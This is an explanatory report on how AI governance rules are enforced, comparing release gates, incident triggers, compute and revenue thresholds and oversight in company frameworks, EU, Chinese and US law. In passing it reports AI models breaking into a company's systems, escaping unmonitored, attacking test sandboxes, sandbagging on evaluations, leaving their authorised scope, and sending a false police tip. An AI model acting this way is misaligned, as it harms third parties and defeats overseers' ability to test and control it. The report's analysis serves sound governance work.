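# How AI governance rules are enforced: gates, triggers, sanctions and escalation

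## The parts of an enforceable rule

AI governance is the set of public and private rules by which governments and companies try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of it has dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop at great expense. The rules are meant to prevent severe harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, cyberattacks that run without human direction, and a model escaping its developer's control. Some of this has already happened. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

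Enforcement is the part of governance that comes after a rule is written. A company's promise to test its models, or a law requiring it to, changes little unless a bad result or a failure to test has consequences.

### Five parts, and what happens without them

An enforceable rule has five parts. The requirement is what a developer must or must not do. The condition is the fact that triggers the rule, such as a test result or an accident. The evidence is what shows that the condition has been met. The consequence is what follows when the condition is met or the developer breaks the requirement. The decision-maker is the committee, agency or court that weighs the evidence and applies the consequence.

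A rule might prohibit releasing a model until it has passed a biological-weapons test. This rule has a requirement (hold the model back) and a condition (a passed test), and it implies a form of evidence (the test results). It doesn't specify who judges the results or what happens to a company that releases the model anyway.

Without the requirement, the company runs its test, publishes the score and releases the model whatever the score was. Some rules work this way and are still useful. SB 53, a California law of September 2025 on frontier models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they release a new model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, archive copy). That provision alone does not stop a developer from releasing a model whose summary reports a bad result.

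If a rule's condition is vague, people will argue about whether it has been met. A model that can list the symptoms of anthrax, for example, has shown very little, since a search engine can do the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more careful threshold. It is a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A model reaches the level that OpenAI calls High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This specifies who gets the help, what it enables and what it is compared with, but a company in a hurry could still decide that the help was not "meaningful".

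Evidence can also fail in more ordinary ways. The company may have tested an earlier version of the model, or its testers may not have tried very hard to draw out the capability. The model may also perform worse under test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework addresses sandbagging with either a testing method that overcomes it or a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what the model can do. And if everyone who has seen the results works for the developer, outsiders have to take its word for them. To address this, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor access to unredacted documents, and have no financial interest in the auditing firm.

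A missing consequence is easy to overlook when the rest of the rule is thorough. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but its penalties section covers only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. The same gap appears in the Illinois act and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the third of the American state laws on frontier models.

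OpenAI's framework had a related gap. At Critical, the level above High, it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out safeguards that met a Critical standard. It did not describe those safeguards, so it was unclear what would end the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. That is a little too strong, because the halt is itself a response.

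The last part of an enforceable rule is the body that decides whether the rule has been met. If the developer reads the biological test as a pass, an outside scientist reads it as a fail, and the rule names no judge, the developer's reading prevails because it holds the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. But a named body may not be independent. New York's law, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying when the developer itself determined that the risk was unreasonable. The amended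 law of 2026 contains no such ban.

### Gates, triggers and sanctions

Rules attach consequences in two main ways, through gates and triggers. A gate forbids an action, usually a release, until someone has shown that a stated condition holds. The biological-weapons rule and a driving test are both gates. A trigger lets activity go on by default but requires a stated response when a stated event or measurement occurs. Examples include a duty to recall a car once its brakes start failing and SB 53's duty to report incidents.

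A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes on someone who has broken a rule, such as a fine, an order or the removal of a product from the market. Sanctions help enforce both gates and triggers. An authority can penalize a developer for releasing a model without passing the test, or for hiding an incident that should have started a response.

Two real rules show how the five parts fit together in a gate and in a trigger.

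| Part | A gate: High biological capability, OpenAI | A trigger: incident reports, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Do not release the model without adequate safeguards against misuse | Report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it |
| Condition | Safeguards meet the company's High standard | A critical safety incident has occurred |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own tests of the model and its safeguards | Whatever the developer discovers; members of the public may also report |
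| Consequence | The model stays unreleased | California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the report; a large developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty |
| Body that decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A court, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring |

The choice between a gate and a trigger matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is the usual situation shortly before a release. A gate blocks the release until the developer shows that the model is safe, whereas a trigger allows the release and leaves the burden of proof with whoever might notice that something has gone wrong.

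The type of rule also determines who bears the burden of delay. Suppose a conclusive biological test takes six weeks longer than planned. Under a gate, the developer loses six weeks of sales, so it has a strong reason to pay for faster testing, but also to lobby for an easier test. Under a trigger, the developer keeps selling the model during those weeks, the public bears any risk, and the developer has some reason not to investigate that risk too closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must clear before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. The company concedes that its new requirements slow releases, and it names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

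Gates are not always better than triggers, because they delay good uses of a model and can only check for dangers that their designers thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that incident reporting can reveal sources of harm that no regulator had listed in advance. This seems a good reason to have triggers even behind a well-designed gate, but it is a weaker reason to rely on them where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

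### One threshold, several uses

A threshold can serve as a gate or a trigger, depending on the consequence the rule attaches to it.

One row of a table in OpenAI's framework contains a trigger and two gates. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then tighten the security around the model, including during development, which is the trigger. It must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, which is one gate. It must also have safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own before employees use it on a large scale, which is the other gate and applies earlier.

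The Critical threshold in cybersecurity had its first serious test in August 2026, with a model called Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, although it had not formally classified the model. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A week later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company again described the evidence as preliminary. The threshold therefore triggered restrictions on the basis of a suspicion, before any decision about release. If it had only barred release, the same test results would have required no change until launch.

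### Scope thresholds

The best-known numbers in AI law are scope thresholds, which determine whom a rule covers, rather than gates or triggers. Bommasani and Singer's group define such a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny.

In California, New York and Illinois, the quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations. The three laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template. Few models exceed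 the compute threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as having systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest this by showing what the model can and cannot do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the stricter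 European rules but outside all three state laws.

Crossing any of these thresholds does not block anything or prove that a model is dangerous. Compute is a popular measure because developers can estimate it before training, whereas they can measure capabilities only afterwards. But it is a poor guide to risk, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and because it doesn't measure how people will use the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if used at all, work best as an easy first filter. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, takes much the same view and adds that the companies' own frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds like OpenAI's.

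A revenue threshold has a different weakness, because small companies can build very capable models. The California study warns against ordinary measures of company size for this reason, and gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. In 2026, New York nevertheless replaced its compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with a revenue-based one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The law still uses compute to define the broader category of frontier developer.

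Lawmakers can attach either a gate or a trigger to a scope threshold, which is probably why people confuse them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of a paragraph from the AI Act's preamble, describes a trigger, under which providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. New York's rule is a gate in form, because it forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so a company could pass through the gate however dangerous its model is.

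### Where the rules come from

AI rules have four sources, and each tends to be strong in some of the five parts and weak in others.

Company safety frameworks are usually the most specific about conditions. The people who write them know the models, and they can revise the text as quickly as the technology changes. The weakness is that the same developer writes the rule, gathers the evidence and decides whether the conditions have been met.

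Statutes provide an outside authority and a sanction. The broadest example is the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission powers ranging from requesting information to removing a model from the market. But legislators must write rules for technology they have not seen. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*) already calls for adjusting the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

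Voluntary accords are public promises that companies make together or to a government. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed among other things to set thresholds for severe risks. According to Crowell & Moring, a recent US executive order also created a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. An accord can spread a practice quickly, but a company can abandon it without legal penalty unless a separate law punishes breaking the promise.

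The fourth source is a hybrid, and SB 53 is the model for it. The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework. It lists ten subjects the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the review of safeguards before a release, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. It does not set the thresholds. But a developer is liable to a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

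If a company's framework says that no model will be released before passing the biological-weapons test, and the company then releases one that failed, it has broken California law. The state imposes the sanction for breaching a gate that the company set itself. Legislators therefore don't have to write technical standards that they could not keep up to date, and promises that companies had already made become legal duties.

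It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. A framework of precise commitments exposes its author to more liability than one of general intentions, and the law requires only that the document describe how the company "approaches" each subject. New York's version is slightly stricter, requiring a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Developers can also change the text. In August 2026, with Astra at or near the Critical line, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained that line, Free Press Journal reported. The company presented the revision as part of a wider tightening of its standards, but SB 53 would equally permit a loosening. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to approve either.

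## Deployment gates: blocking a release until a condition is met

A deployment gate blocks a release, or some other stated use of a model, only until the developer meets a condition. A ban has no such condition. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited "nudification" systems, which turn pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent, and a company whose product exists to do this cannot enter the European market by passing tests. A duty to publish results is weaker than a gate, because a developer can meet it by publishing bad results. Under a gate, a developer whose tests go badly has to change the model, add safeguards or give up the release.

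The developer itself, an outside assessor or the state may decide whether a gate's condition has been met. The conditions also differ. The simplest case for a developer to make is that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but this gets harder with each stronger model. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to show that safeguards will keep people, and the model itself, from using it. No single test score can establish this, because the safeguards are a combination of filters, monitors and access rules. For some gates, the developer only has to comply with a list of legal requirements. A gate can block training, use by the developer's own staff, a limited release to chosen customers, or a release to the public.

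The table compares gates that already exist in company policy or in law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind impose gates on their own releases. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models and a separate check on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. China registers chatbots and similar services.

| Gate | Who holds the key | What someone must show | What it blocks |
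|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, High level | The company's leadership | Safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm far enough | Public release; in cybersecurity also large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI's framework, Critical level | The company's leadership | Safeguards and security meet a Critical standard | Further development |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A governance body inside the company | A written argument that the model is safe enough | General release; for AI research capabilities also large-scale internal use |
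| EU code of practice | The provider, under the Commission's supervision | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | Development, release and use |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider or an accredited outside body | The system meets the AI Act's requirements | Sale and use in the EU |
| China's registration | The Cyberspace Administration of China | The service passes a security assessment | Service to the public |

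### Gates that developers hold themselves

Company safety frameworks date from 2023. METR, the research group that introduced the idea, counts twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good one to follow step by step because the company has since had to use its highest level. The thresholds OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026 come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025.

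Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model, having chosen in advance a score for each test that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker might get round the public version's refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The process covers every frontier model meant for customers, internal agents that substantially extend the frontier, and older models whose conditions of use change, for example if the company wants to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone run it).

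The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment or adversarial testing by outside experts. A score above the test's cutoff is not decisive, because the framework leaves the finding to "holistic judgment". This protects the company against a badly designed test, but it also gives a committee under commercial pressure some room to discount a valid result.

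If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each one, it describes the safeguards and how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. The leadership makes the decision.

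At the High level, the release gate covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the remaining area, AI self-improvement, the framework requires tighter security but no particular safeguard for release. High in this area means that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

The Critical level blocks development itself, and its thresholds are much higher. A model reaches Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological weapon from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could confirm this sign only after months of the acceleration it was worried about, so the framework adds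 an earlier one, a research agent better than human scientists.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar gate, based on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and automated AI research, among other dangers, and runs early-warning tests meant to give notice before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, and general release waits until a governance body inside the company finds the case adequate. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research.

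A safety case has an advantage over a list of safeguards because a reviewer can challenge a particular step in the argument. But each company still judges its own argument.

Outside assessors would solve this problem if a release needed their approval. OpenAI has so far given them access but no power to block a release. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models from the inside. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Among other things, it will check whether training has rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but objects that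 the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The shortfall matters more for the quality of the reports than for the gate, since under the framework OpenAI's leadership would decide on a release however much the assessors had seen.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, as it had suspected in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then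 tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took over the host computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it got from an ordinary user's account to full control.

At this point, version 2 of the framework calls for development to halt. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August, it still described the update as future work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

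In practice the halt was partial. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company committed on 7 August to slowing development until it had the right safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. The halt was mostly over when, four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, the finding that requires a halt. OpenAI deserves credit for acting so early. But the same post also declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so outsiders had no time in between to question either judgment.

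The evidence for the safeguards varies in strength. In jailbreak tests, where testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals. To catch these, OpenAI was relying on classifiers that screen conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. OpenAI also tested for danger from the model itself. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it gave each model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, although tests modelled on a past incident are a poor guide to how a model will behave in different circumstances.

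OpenAI then gave different users different levels of access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". But the company limited the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue to get access next. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work.

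The framework allows a release like this because one of the claims that can satisfy its gate is "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get a capability are not the ones who would misuse it. A limited release is often sensible when a capability helps defenders as much as attackers. But safety then depends on whether the company can identify the customers who would misuse the capability, rather than on whether the model itself is safe.

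In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI said that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI shelved this model because of its conduct, whereas the Critical finding on GPT-6 Astra concerned capability. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date because it stayed within scope. The shelving is good evidence that a company can block its own release at real commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that other companies will do the same, or that OpenAI will do so again when a competitor is close behind, since no American regulator had to approve either decision.

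### Gates in European and Chinese law

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, follows the model of company frameworks but adds oversight by a regulator. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory first defines risk tiers, based largely on what a model can do, and states which tiers it would accept, with a margin for error. It then assesses its model against those tiers and may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

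This risk-acceptance step is a true gate, and on paper it covers development as well as release. The provider still writes the criteria and decides whether to proceed, but it has to report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which can dispute it. OpenAI addresses these duties and California's in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The risk processes in that document apply to models the company has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets round human oversight.

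Europe has long used conformity assessment for products such as toys and medical equipment, and the AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems. The requirement depends on how the AI is used, so a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model like GPT-6 must go through assessment, but the model itself does not. The provider has to show, among other things, that it manages risks, trains on suitable data, keeps logs and allows for human oversight. It compiles a technical file, checks the system against the requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. It may sell the system only after completing these steps, and must repeat the process if the system is substantially modified.

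The law assigns the pre-release check to different parties depending on how the system will be used. For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed purposes, the provider does the check itself. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, an accredited outside body must do it unless the provider has followed official European standards. AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for such devices, which usually involves an outside body. These requirements do not yet block any release, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

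In China, a state agency decides whether some generative AI services can launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The provider tests its own service and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the application to the national office. According to the agency, 346 services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

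A technical standard from 2024 sets the pass marks. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breach of trade secrets. At least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

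These conditions are unusually definite, but they mostly concern the content a service generates. A model could meet them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so this gate does not cover accidents inside a laboratory.

Few other governments can block a release. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

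### American bills and the burden of proof

The US bills that came closest to creating a statutory gate failed or were changed before becoming law. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

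Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in a risky setting. These objections concern the threshold for coverage more than the gate. Legislators could have addressed them by changing who was covered, but California instead passed SB 53, which has no such gate.

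The ban in the first version of New York's RAISE Act used the same "unreasonable risk" wording. Some summaries still list the ban because they describe the June 2025 text rather than the amended one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and no developer could deploy one without taking part and handing over whatever the department requested, including code and weights. The bill requires only participation, so a developer whose model did terribly in the tests would still have complied. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, which Congress would have to consider. A year later there was still no federal gate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need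 to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on capability and promised support for state laws until Congress acts.

The history of drug approval helps show how much these proposals differ. Under the American drug law of 1938, a manufacturer filed an application and could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so a drug could go on sale because the agency was slow or short of staff. Since 1962 the manufacturer has had to wait for approval, which means that delays at the agency keep the drug off the market. The manufacturer has also had to supply substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe.

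By this measure SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act were fairly weak gates. Both prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would have assessed the risk itself. The attorney general would have had to prove in court, after the release, that the risk had been unreasonable, as a plaintiff must in an ordinary lawsuit. China's registration is much closer to modern drug approval, and so is conformity assessment when an outside body carries it out.

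AI regulators should not copy the drug system wholesale. A drug trial counts what happens to patients who take identical tablets, but a model behaves differently when a user gives it new tools or words a request more cleverly. The worst harms from a model are also ones that nobody wants to observe even once. Even with the full powers of the Food and Drug Administration, an AI regulator would still have to work out what evidence to ask for.

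### What an imperfect test lets through

Every gate depends on a test that passes some dangerous models and blocks some safe ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test blocks 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones.

The gate then blocks 40 dangerous models and lets 10 through. It also blocks 95 of the 950 safe models and passes 855. Altogether 865 models pass, and 10 of them are dangerous, which is about 1.2%. Without the gate it would have been 5%. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly stops, then the dangerous share of the models that pass is

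*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This rather mediocre test still blocks four-fifths of the dangerous models. But 95 of the 135 models it blocks are safe, so a developer who complains that its model was wrongly blocked will be right about 70% of the time. Anyone who runs a gate like this can expect regular, justified complaints and some pressure to relax it.

A stricter test blocks more safe models as well as more dangerous ones. Suppose a new version catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly stops 20% of the safe ones. Now 5 dangerous models get through, and their share of the models that pass falls to about 0.7%. But the gate blocks 95 more safe models to stop 5 more dangerous ones, or 19 for each. The change is worth making if releasing one dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back one safe model. That condition is easy to meet when the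 danger is a biological weapon, but not when it is a model that writes rude emails.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If capabilities advance until half of the 1,000 models are dangerous, the original test passes 100 dangerous models and 450 safe ones, so 18% of the models that pass are dangerous. A developer that relies on the same evaluation every year therefore gets weaker assurance from it as dangerous models become more common, even if the evaluation remains just as accurate.

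Real gates let through more dangerous models than this, for two reasons. First, developers can try again. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time it is tested, and its developer resubmits it with cosmetic changes, the chance that it passes at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A gate therefore needs a rule about retesting, such as requiring developers to show what they changed. Second, a test may catch the more dangerous models less often than its average catch rate suggests. A model that can recognise a test and deliberately underperform is probably one of these, and it is also the one the test is most likely to miss.

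### Moving the gate back to training

A release gate applies at the end of development, but a model can do harm before then, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Schwab and colleagues note that in the same month, July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. In these cases, the danger came from the testing that was supposed to inform a gate.

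Use by a developer's own staff raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company had given to a limited number of people internally. The model behaved in ways that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A gate at public release would have come too late to prevent these failures, and it might not have stopped the model anyway if it relied on the old tests.

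The natural response is to add earlier gates. Drug law has long required a company to file its plans before the first trial in humans, and the Food and Drug Administration then has 30 days to stop the trial. OpenAI published guidelines for training on 29 September 2026, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results, and work towards a safety case built on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

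The guidelines advise developers to remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that try to exploit the test environment, and attack their own sandboxes (closed environments for running models) to find gaps before a model does. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress, which is the part of the advice most like a gate. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so they could supplement a release gate but not replace one.

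By November OpenAI had put part of this into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs a link to an approved safety case. Each job carries an identification number, and the system that produces the model's output checks with a central service, Control Room, whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request. This improves on a written rule, which busy researchers might forget, and on an ordinary monitoring tool, which leaves the model running unwatched when it fails.

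Early gates require different evidence because the finished model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet rely on their alignment, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During training, the company has to show that a model couldn't get out even if it tried. Evidence about the model's own behaviour matters more later, when employees and customers give it access to real systems.

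The weakness of a gate on training is that somebody has to decide how strict it should be before anyone knows what the model can do. According to Constantin, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July, because the company had underestimated the model. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. At this scale that is a lot of money, which creates a continuing incentive to classify models as not needing it.

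Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed extending capability gates to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI favours setting these limits using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) alongside other tests. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

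Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, long before a model is ready for an elaborate test of its hacking skills. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became considerably more capable. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

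## Triggers: starting a response when something happens

A trigger lets work continue until something happens, but someone then has to notice the event, recognise that the rule covers it, and act in time, which can be hard. In July 2026 an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

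### The parts of a trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide what to watch, what threshold to set, who must notice when something crosses it, how long they have, and what they must then do.

A trigger may be a test score, an event, or the amount of training a model has had. It works only if somebody is monitoring for it, and OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July. The trigger's wording determines which events count, and lawyers may argue over every word. The developer is almost always the one that must notice, because it has the logs. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. In AGORA's copy of the law, California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

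A time limit needs a starting point as well as a length. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within about two weeks of discovering it, so it would probably have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery. But such a deadline doesn't address slow detection, and it even slightly favors a developer that doesn't look very hard for incidents. That is a reason to pair it with a separate duty to monitor.

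The response can be fixed in advance or left to discussion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the company frameworks in force in 2025, and most of them fixed only the first step. At Anthropic, certain changes in a model automatically triggered full testing, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what the results meant. Meta's framework gave examples of safeguards and left the choice to a later risk assessment. xAI listed safeguards without connecting them to its thresholds, so crossing a threshold did not commit the company to any particular safeguard.

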